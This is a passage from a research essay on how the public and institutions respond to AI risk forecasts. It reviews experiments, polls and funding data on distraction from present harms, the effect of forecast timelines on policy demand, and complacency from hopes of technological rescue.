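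Some evidence supports a finite pool of worry. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets contained less fear and anger. A follow-up study of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found that this relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. Tweets are an indirect measure of worry, though, because the people who kept posting about the climate in months with many COVID-19 deaths may have been calmer, or more professional, than those who stopped.

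The most serious contrary evidence is in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022), which used a large British panel survey from November 2019 and June 2020. Respondents rated their preference between protecting the environment and economic growth on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average answer moved towards growth by about 0.3 points. The share who named the climate or the environment as the country's most important issue fell by about one percentage point. Beiser-McGrath attributes these shifts to the pandemic, assuming that nothing else changed concern over those months.

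This survey and the one by Evensen and colleagues covered the same country and ended in the same month, so their results probably differ because of the questions used. People can rate both climate change and COVID-19 as very serious, but they can name only one most important issue. The pandemic seems to have barely changed how serious people thought climate change was, while making it a lower priority for them. The effect was small, but it is closer to what critics of AI forecasts fear than a loss of worry would be, because governments also have to rank problems.

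The threat people focus on may also affect which policies they support. Gregersen and colleagues describe *Credible Threat*, a 2020 experiment in which American internet users answered questions about either the pandemic or climate change. Participants tended to support policies that dealt with the threat they had been thinking about.

The pandemic studies also suggest a reason to doubt that extinction warnings would crowd out coverage of other AI harms. According to the 2020 poster, when COVID-19 took up more of the news, terrorism and climate change got less coverage, but unemployment and the economy got more, presumably because the virus was causing economic trouble. Two harms from the same technology may be linked in a similar way, so that coverage of one leads to coverage of the other. A journalist who starts covering AI because of an extinction warning will need more stories, and some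 of those may be about present harms.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis directly on AI. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024, with their hypotheses recorded in advance. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

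Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real news headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

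Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures: capability (how likely AI was to cause the problem, or to be able to cause it), likelihood (the chance of the problem occurring within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it occurred). Hoes and Gilardi used only the capability question in Study 1, but came to think it might mix up likelihood and impact. They asked about those two separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

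The warnings made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 (7% of the scale's range) and 0.25 points in Study 3.

If the distraction hypothesis is correct, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows what happened to them.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential-risk headlines | P | Adjusted P |
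|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, three or four P values should fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, and the adjusted P value corrects for this.

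Six of the seven changes are increases. Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 clearly survives the adjustment. In that study, people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm. Worry may have spread from one AI risk to another, as it did between COVID-19 and the climate.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly misses the significance threshold, and distraction would most likely appear in ratings of impact. Someone who has just read five headlines about human extinction might still believe that AI will produce deepfakes and biased decisions, but think that they matter less.

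Study 3 did not replicate this fall. It found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error, inferred from the P value, of roughly 0.3 points either way. That result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42, and the two estimates differ by more than sampling error would usually produce. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might explain the gap, or the first result might have been a fluke. Giving the two studies equal weight produces a fall of about 0.15 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

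The impact scale may also be poor at detecting changes in priorities. In Study 3, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms and of benefits. They probably did not think the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software, so they may have used the scale to indicate that all of these things would be significant.

In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* declared the distraction claim simply untrue on the basis of this study. Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, a claim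 that fits the data better than her paper's title does.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked about priorities and policy, but their article gives no figures for the answers. In Study 1 they asked how important other societal issues were, had people rank AI risks by impact, and gave them a chance to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. In Study 2 they added a ranking by likelihood and questions about support for AI regulation. These results would be more informative than the ratings, because a ranking forces people to put one risk below another, and signing a petition takes at least a little effort.

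Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following years of news coverage. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilize the public over AI risk, credits films such as *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth* with making their subjects much more prominent, and no online survey reproduces such exposure. The participants had also lived through 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies signed a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction, so many in the control group must have already heard such warnings. The experiments therefore measured the effect of a few more headlines, and any distraction that had already happened would have affected every group equally.

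### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Interest in existential risk rose sharply between March and May 2023, after the release of the AI model GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the statement on extinction. Late that year, an AI governance researcher checked whether people working on present harms had lost attention or money as a result. The researcher, who admitted to being closer to those who worry about existential risk, considered each piece of evidence weak.

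Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" all became more common after the surge. But general interest in AI was also growing, which could have hidden a distraction effect. The researcher tried to remove this influence with a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022. In that model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The researcher named copyright as the one possible case of distraction, but searches for "AI ethics" also fell by 0.1, and the margin of error excluded zero.

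These estimates are correct only if nothing apart from general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, and the researcher accepted that this was unrealistic. For example, news of a copyright lawsuit could lead people to search for copyright in a week when extinction happened to be out of the news, and the model would wrongly show distraction.

Critics of AI's present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Prominent critics such as Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan saw sudden jumps around the time of the surge or soon after. Several of these critics were publicly disputing the extinction warnings, so the warnings may have given them a larger audience.

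Funding for work on present harms did not stop either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on such harms, but did not say when they would spend it. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, however, so some of these decisions may predate the surge. The grants also came from a few donors who already cared about these problems and were probably the least likely to be distracted by extinction warnings.

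The evidence from government activity was mixed. The American executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, but three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI summit in November were on subjects related to existential risk.

Given this evidence, support for work on present harms probably did not collapse in the first months after the extinction warnings. The evidence provides little information about slower or smaller effects, and nobody knows how much attention and money the same organisations would have received without the warnings.

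### Ministers, editors and funders

A survey respondent can rate every risk nine out of ten, but people who run institutions have to choose between risks. A minister has limited time, a newspaper has one front page, and a research council that funds one project usually has to reject another. During the pandemic, attention was much easier to displace than worry, so warnings of catastrophe seem more likely to distract institutions from present harms than to lower the public's stated concern about them. Critics of SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, made this kind of claim, arguing that such bills steer American debate towards speculative threats.

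A test of this claim should measure the total attention given to present harms, rather than their share of the attention given to AI. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings it holds ten, five of them about extinction. Present harms now account for half of the AI hearings instead of all of them, which a critic could call distraction, but the number of hearings on present harms has risen from four to five. If the committee's total workload is fixed, the six extra hearings have displaced work on other subjects, perhaps pensions or transport. The distraction hypothesis would be right about this committee only if it held fewer than four hearings on present harms, or held the same number and did less about them.

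A researcher could make such counts from parliamentary records, newspaper archives and lists of research grants. Estimating what would have happened without the warnings is harder, because a new AI model can prompt fears of extinction and complaints about deepfakes in the same week. The researcher could compare legislatures that use the same AI products but have heard very different amounts about extinction.

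Even a clear fall in hearings on present harms would not prove that the committee had made a mistake. Agar and Vilaça distinguish between worry that grows because of new evidence about a threat and worry that grows for another reason, such as a successful film. A committee that shifts hearings to extinction risk because researchers have found good evidence of danger is setting priorities, and the people who lose hearings may have the smaller problem. The critics have a fair complaint if the committee does so because the story is more exciting. Agar and Vilaça suspect that films explain some of the current worry about superintelligence, but they do not estimate how much worry the threat deserves. Without such an estimate, people who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about whether the same list of hearings shows distraction.

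## Do nearer dates make people want more preparation?

Experiments so far suggest that a forecast's date alone hardly affects what people want governments to do. Someone who expects AI to take over most office work in two years does have a more pressing reason to want retraining schemes than someone who expects it in forty, so a forecaster who publicizes a short timeline might hope to raise public demand for preparation.

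### Why a near threat should feel more real

The psychological case for expecting an effect comes from construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman (2010) set out in its general form in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant. Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself, here and now. An event can be distant in time or space, socially distant because it happens to other people, or hypothetically distant because it may never happen.

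*Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* describes a 1998 experiment in which Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing things either next year or tomorrow. People who imagined moving into a new apartment next year tended to think of it as "starting a new life", while those who imagined moving tomorrow thought of packing boxes. Similarly, a worker who hears that AI will take jobs in 2060 may think about the future of the economy, while one who hears it will happen in 2026 may think about their mortgage.

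The theory is about how abstractly people think. Applying it to demand for preparation requires two more assumptions, either of which could be wrong: that thinking concretely about a threat makes people worry more, and that worried people support measures against it.

Researchers have mostly tested these ideas on climate change, with mixed results. Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, cite one review that found messages making climate change seem closer work only under some conditions, and another that found people may not see it as very distant to begin with. In support of such messages, they cite Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, who tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one that made climate change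 seem closer did most to strengthen the belief that it threatens society, but one that encouraged people to feel connected to future generations did most to raise support for climate policy.

Nobel and Hiscox also ran their own experiment, which measured behaviour. Before the 2023 wildfire season, an Australian bank emailed 12,985 customers in fire-prone areas about protecting their homes, and half of the emails named the customer's suburb. Of the customers whose email named their suburb, 62 (0.96%) clicked for more advice, compared with 31 (0.48%) of the others. Naming the suburb doubled the response, but more than 99% of those customers still did not click. The emails had an advantage over most AI forecasts because they offered advice that homeowners could follow themselves.

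### Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of AI timelines directly in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause widespread job loss, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The texts listed occupations at risk, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The fourth group, the control, read no forecast.

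Comparing the three groups given different dates with one another shows the effect of a nearer date, and comparing all three with the control group shows the effect of hearing any such forecast.

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, nor did they raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups, they found that reading a forecast increased concern about technological unemployment but had no detectable effect on policy preferences.

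The experiment was large enough to find a moderate effect. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). Menon and Zhang could have missed a smaller effect from a shorter timeline, but an effect that small probably wouldn't change the politics of retraining.

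UC Merced's press summary, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), opens by reporting that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, which gives a slightly different impression from the article's abstract. It later agrees with the abstract that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about distant ones. It adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, the opposite of what one would expect from psychological distance.

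The policy result fits three of Zhang's earlier experiments, summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). She made people more aware of workplace automation and found no increase in support for policies to prepare workers. Those experiments predate ChatGPT, so the later result was not just a reaction to publicity around chatbots.

### Why might 2060 be more worrying than 2026?

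Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. In March 2024, a forecast of mass job loss by 2026 gave employers less than three years to replace teachers and nurses. A reader could reasonably decide that the experts were exaggerating and ignore the whole message.

A Swedish survey from the same year makes this explanation plausible. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 people whether AI would ever lead to machines that could do every kind of job as well as humans. Only 28% thought so, and they tended to expect it to take more than twenty years. A date of 2060 would have fitted their expectations much better than 2026.

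American data suggest the opposite. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the typical American adult in 2023 expected human-level AI soon. But the survey let respondents decide what "human-level" meant, and someone can believe a chatbot will soon be as clever as a person without believing it will replace nurses. Americans may therefore have expected human-level AI soon while finding it far-fetched that mass job loss would come soon too.

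The 2060 result may also be due to chance. A single significant result is weak evidence when researchers compare three groups with a control group on several questions. And although the 2060 forecast had a significant effect and the 2026 forecast did not, the two effects may not differ significantly from each other. This evidence is too weak to justify advising forecasters to give later dates in order to worry people more.

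A bigger difficulty is that, according to the press summary, the forecasts did not meaningfully change participants' own estimates of when jobs would disappear. If that is right, the experiment shows that a short text with an early date has little effect on public opinion, but it leaves open how people would behave if they came to believe the early date, perhaps after watching colleagues lose their jobs.

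Even people who believed the 2026 forecast could sensibly have become more worried but less interested in retraining, because a new scheme takes time to organize and might reach few workers before then. This reasoning applies less well to a basic income, which would be most useful if the job losses came quickly.

Social distance, the sense that a risk mainly affects other people, is another possible reason for the weak response. *Substance or Spectacle?*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, analyses a Pew survey in which nearly three in four workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers in general, but only one in three were concerned for themselves. Changing the forecast date from 2060 to 2026 gives workers no more reason to think they will lose their own jobs.

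### Putting people into the story

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make risks feel personal by having people write about them. Participants first told an AI system about their circumstances. The system used their answers to write the opening of a story about their own lives and worked out how events might affect them. Whenever they paused, it offered short continuations, which they could accept or ignore. They wrote for six or seven minutes.

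The first of two preregistered experiments was about science funding and had 1,007 participants. In its stories, people had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, 894 participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Both topics were policy risks that most people had never experienced, though neither was AI.

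Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the system with two controls. Some people read an expert-written story on the same issue. In the science-funding experiment, the story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, and in the satellite experiment, it was a scenario from a NATO workshop. Others used the system to write an unrelated story, such as one about meeting a celebrity. The second control is important because any enjoyable writing task might make people more agreeable.

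The table gives the results in standard deviations. "Closeness" is how relevant and easy to imagine people found the issue. The last column is the difference between the two comparisons, which estimates the effect of reading the expert's story by itself.

| Topic and outcome | Personal story compared with expert's story | Personal story compared with unrelated writing | Expert's story compared with unrelated writing (implied) |
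|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Science funding, policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) | −0.06 |
| Satellites, closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Satellites, policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

An effect of 0.67 is large for seven minutes of writing. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who wrote about a satellite attack supported satellite security more strongly than about three-quarters of those who wrote about something else. Those who wrote about an attack became more willing to spend money on satellite security and to oppose politicians who would cut its funding.

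The last column is more relevant to ordinary forecasts, because people read forecasts rather than write them. The experts' stories made both issues feel considerably closer but hardly changed what people wanted done. Similarly, Menon and Zhang found that a short text about AI and jobs raised concern but had no effect on policy preferences.

Personal writing made satellites and science funding feel closer by about the same amount, but changed policy attitudes far more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In that experiment, the effect on attitudes came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers also changed the attitude questions between the two experiments.

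Menon and Zhang may have tested their forecasts on policies about which opinions are hard to change. Americans have argued about basic income and retraining for years, so many participants probably had an opinion before reading about AI. A forecast might have more influence on support for a measure people have never considered, such as a licence for training large AI models. That influence would probably shrink as AI policy became a familiar political subject.

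Doubts about 2026 may not fully explain why that date had so little effect, because a story can evidently influence people on average even when some of them find it far-fetched. In the satellite experiment, participants complained most often that the story was implausible, and one found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes still moved more in that experiment than in the other.

Some participants became so absorbed in their own troubles that they forgot about the policy. In the satellite experiment, some complained that the story showed their day going wrong without explaining how better security would have prevented it. A forecast of job loss can have the same gap if it describes the unemployed lawyer in detail but not how retraining would help her.

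Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after the writing, so how long the effect lasted is unknown. The system also combines personal details, a ready-made opening and active writing, and the experiments cannot show which of these mattered. The researchers acknowledge that the system could make an invented risk feel as close as a real one.

### Frightening people with and without a remedy

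Health researchers have studied alarming messages, which they call fear appeals, for much longer. A fear appeal describes a serious threat and usually recommends something people can do about it, such as giving up smoking or getting a vaccine.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest review of fear appeals. It combined 127 research articles on experiments from 1962 to 2014, covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Fear appeals influenced people in the intended direction in nearly all circumstances. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

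Other researchers expect fear to backfire. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts how Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions in 1953. People may stop paying attention, turn against whoever is warning them, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarizes a later theory, the extended parallel process model, which attributes such reactions to doubts about the remedy. In this model, frightened people try to control the danger if they believe that a remedy works and that they can carry it out. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead, often by dismissing the message.

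The review by Tannenbaum and colleagues suggests that frightening forecasts are unlikely to cause a general backlash, but most AI forecasts differ from the messages health researchers test. A smoker can throw away a packet of cigarettes, while someone who reads that superhuman AI will probably arrive in 2027 has nothing comparable to do, and a forecast that gives only a date doesn't recommend any action. Protection would have to come from governments or companies, so efficacy here means believing that some policy would work and that the people in charge would adopt it.

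In a May 2026 poll, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). People who held this view were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs. Their views fit the problematic combination of high threat and low efficacy described in the parallel process model.

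Fatalism could keep people out of politics. Avery Goods, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, found that people with an apocalyptic outlook were less motivated to vote and less likely to take part in politics in other ways. She warns that their pessimism could be self-fulfilling. Her finding is a correlation, though, and people who already feel shut out of politics may be more likely to expect the worst.

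Fear appeals also tend to have less effect on what people do than on what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages often improved attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. The only study that measured whether people got vaccinated found that adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus made no difference. Fear appeals about AI similarly seem likely to have more effect on whether people tell a pollster that AI needs regulation than on whether they choose a candidate for that reason.

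### American opinion in 2026

Menon and Zhang's data are from March 2024, and Americans have heard a lot about AI since. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

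These figures count against a strong version of the fatalism argument. Most Americans doubt that the government will handle AI well, yet large majorities still want it to act. But supporting a policy in a poll takes no effort, and some supporters may have given up on getting it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told reporters covering the AP-NORC poll that there was nothing he could do to control AI.

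The polls cannot show whether nearer forecasts caused this demand. Other events may also have contributed, since by October the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. Worry about jobs was already widespread in August 2025, when a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans feared AI would put too many people permanently out of work, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI*. The pollsters also asked different questions, so their results cannot be combined into a trend from 2024 to 2026.

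People's preferences also depend on the alternatives they are offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. It found that 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative was one subject to safety rules and job protections. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in web panels and described the rules in attractive terms, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, changing the alternative shifted support by 19 points, far more than anything Menon and Zhang found from changing the date.

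The same survey found 86% in favour of a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. A nearer date can't raise support that high by much, but it might change how much people would give up to get the switch. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September most Americans wanted to slow AI down and also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Researchers could test the effect of timelines better by giving some people a date of 2028 and others 2050, then asking them to choose between those aims, than by asking again whether they want safety. If half of each group also read about a specific measure and the evidence that it works, the experiment could show whether an early date has more effect when people know how they could use the time.

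## Does expecting technology to save or end the world breed complacency?

A forecast of drastic change could reduce preparation by making people either hopeful or despairing. Someone who thinks AI will soon solve climate change has less reason to put up with a carbon tax today, while someone who thinks AI will kill everyone by 2035 has little reason to worry about sea levels in 2080.

Preparing less can be sensible. A town that is certain to have a flood barrier by next spring shouldn't buy ten years' worth of sandbags. Relaxing is a mistake only if people do it more than the chance of rescue or ruin justifies. Researchers have mostly measured whether people relax at all, which is easier than judging whether they relax too much. Much of their evidence concerns climate change, where people have argued for decades about whether the promise of a technical solution makes people less willing to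 act.

### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave an example of the hopeful reasoning when he testified to the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 9 April 2025 about AI's demand for electricity. According to Iyer's *Transcript* (2025), he thought the most likely estimate was that data centres would need another 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. He noted that a typical American nuclear plant supplies about one gigawatt. He asked for energy of every kind, renewable or not.

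The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, asked how this fitted with dealing with climate change. Schmidt replied that climate change was real, but that AI would help Americans discover new materials and energy sources. He argued that the country should invest in whatever power it could get now, because these discoveries would make the future "so much cleaner".

He had been blunter at an AI and energy summit run by his think tank. 3DTested quotes him as saying that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that this view treats climate change as a problem to be solved by an invention and hides the need for political will and international cooperation.

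Suppose the extra power plants in Schmidt's bet emit 10 units of carbon dioxide, and AI has some chance of later preventing 100 units. Ignoring the damage done in the meantime, the bet does more good than harm on average if that chance is above 10%. Someone who expects AGI within a few years could easily believe it is.

But this calculation assumes that AI needs the dirty power. If clean power could run the same data centres, the country would get the same discoveries without the 10 units. David Turk, deputy energy secretary under President Biden, told the committee that renewables and storage would make up 93% of new capacity in 2025 and were the quickest to build. Schmidt guessed that renewables could meet only 25–30% of the need, but he didn't want to abandon them, and he corrected a congressman who said they could not power data centres continuously.

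The calculation also depends on AI being able to reduce emissions without the coordination Schmidt despaired of. But a new energy source reduces emissions only if somebody permits it, builds it and connects it to the grid. Schmidt complained that transmission projects take 18 years on average, and asked Congress to override local rules to speed them up. He was asking for better coordination, which a better battery would need as much as a data centre does.

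It is hard to tell whether his argument changed anyone's mind. Guthrie repeated it in his opening statement and said he could not build a broad coalition for more energy without addressing the climate. But many of Guthrie's colleagues already wanted more gas and coal, and the day before the hearing, President Trump had signed orders to keep ageing coal plants open. The promise of a clean future may have done more to justify a policy to doubters than to persuade its supporters.

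DeSmog's *AI Energy Demand Can Keep Fossil Fuels Alive* (2025) points out that in late 2024 the International Energy Agency forecast that more than 150 years of growth in fossil fuel demand was nearing its end.

### Faith in science and organic pasta

*Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (Meijers and Rutjens, 2014) reports four psychology experiments in which confidence in technology made people less careful about the environment.

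AXA Foundation's *Is science always the environment's best friends?* describes research in which students read one of two versions of a short newspaper article about science. One version praised medical advances and new technologies for fighting climate change. The other emphasized that technical solutions are limited and that deadly problems such as cancer remain unsolved.

In one of the experiments, participants then said whether they intended to do things like wash their clothes at a lower temperature to help the environment. On a virtual shopping trip, they also chose one of three products, one of which was organic, in each of six categories, such as pasta and beans. Pacific Standard's *Faith in Scientific Progress Decreases Eco-Friendly Behavior* reports that those who had read about rapid progress had less environmentally friendly attitudes and intentions, and chose fewer organic products.

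Meijers and Rutjens explained this result with compensatory control theory, rather than the more obvious possibility that the students expected scientists to take care of the problem. According to the theory, people dislike feeling that the world is disorderly. They can restore a sense of order by taking control themselves, or by believing that something else, such as God or a government, is in control. Belief in scientific progress can play the same role. A student who has just read that scientists are mastering the world's problems finds the world less chaotic, and so has less need to restore order by choosing the organic beans.

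If the students relaxed because they expected a technical solution, their behaviour should depend on which technology they had read about. News of a cancer cure, for example, should not affect how they wash their clothes. If they relaxed because the world felt more orderly, any good news about science might relax them, including a forecast that AI will cure diseases.

The gap between the two groups could arise because praise of science made people relax or because criticism of it alarmed them. Only a comparison with people who read a neutral article, or none, can separate these explanations. The tasks also had very low stakes. A student who picks ordinary pasta in an imaginary shop might still vote for a party that promises to cut emissions.

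A ministry also has no equivalent of an individual's need for a sense of order. A minister might feel that need, but her civil servants have to submit emissions figures whether or not the world seems orderly to them. These experiments are therefore much better evidence about households than about governments.

### What people want after hearing that AI will help

In a more recent experiment, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) asked 2,142 Americans about policy and tested messages about AI itself. A control group read no message. A second group read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and that together with efficiency policies and low-carbon power it could cut energy use by 40% and carbon emissions by up to 90%. A third group read that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity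 in a year as Ireland.

The table shows how each text changed the answers, compared with the control group. All the scales run from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 (P below 0.0001) | −29.4 (P below 0.0001) |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (P = 0.069) | +5.4 (P = 0.027) |
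| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 (P below 0.0001) | −6.3 (P = 0.017) |
| Preference for a traditional thermostat over an AI-enabled one | −11.2 (P = 0.002) | −2.3 (not significant) |

The positive text made people much more optimistic but hardly changed their views on regulation. Brodeur and colleagues list lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages in their abstract, but acknowledge in the article that the fall of 4.2 points is not significant at the usual 5% level. Their P values are also one-sided, so they count only changes in the direction the researchers had predicted. The more common two-sided test would double them to about 0.14 for the positive text and 0.054 for the negative one, so neither effect on regulation would be significant at the 5% level.

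The P value implies a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the true effect of the positive text could be anywhere from a 10-point fall to a 1-point rise. Even a 10-point fall would leave most of the support in place, since the control group averaged about 42.

The rise in support for subsidies is far clearer, and it is evidence against a simple story of complacency. People who read that AI could help with climate change were more likely to want the government to pay for that help. Brodeur and colleagues note that this may be partly because the text and the subsidy were both about energy efficiency in buildings. A text about AI inventing fusion power might not have increased support for subsidizing thermostats.

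The regulation question was also about AI companies rather than emissions in general. If AI saves energy, people have a good reason to want less environmental regulation of the firms that make it, and they can want this without worrying less about the climate. To detect complacency, researchers would have to ask whether people hopeful about AI become less willing to support measures unrelated to AI, such as a tax on petrol.

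The positive text conflicted with Schmidt's bet. In that text, AI produced an 8% saving under current policy, and the much larger figures depended on efficiency rules and clean power. A reader who took it seriously would have less reason to choose AI instead of coordination.

These results apply to governments a little better than those of the shopping task, because politicians pay attention to what voters want. They suggest that hopeful messages about AI would make subsidies easier to pass and perhaps make rules slightly harder to pass. But as with Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, the effect of one short text is a poor guide to the effect of years of messages.

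### Removing carbon and dimming the sun

The closest test of Schmidt's reasoning comes from research on two technologies that might limit climate change without cutting emissions. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, using machines or trees, for example. Solar geoengineering would reflect some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when something protects them from the consequences. A public that knows about carbon removal, for instance, may stop supporting emissions cuts.

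In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) found some evidence that learning about carbon removal can make people complacent about climate change. They surveyed 984 American adults and had some of them read about a form of carbon removal. People saw climate change as less of a threat if they had read about carbon removal in general, machines that capture carbon from the air, or burning plants for energy and storing the carbon. Those who saw less of a threat in turn gave less support to policies for cutting emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about reforestation had no such effect.

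This effect is indirect. The researchers randomly chose who read about carbon removal, so they can be fairly confident that the reading reduced the sense of threat. But they did not randomly assign the sense of threat itself, so its link to policy support could have other causes. In some cases, reading about carbon removal also raised support in ways unrelated to threat, which partly offset the indirect loss.

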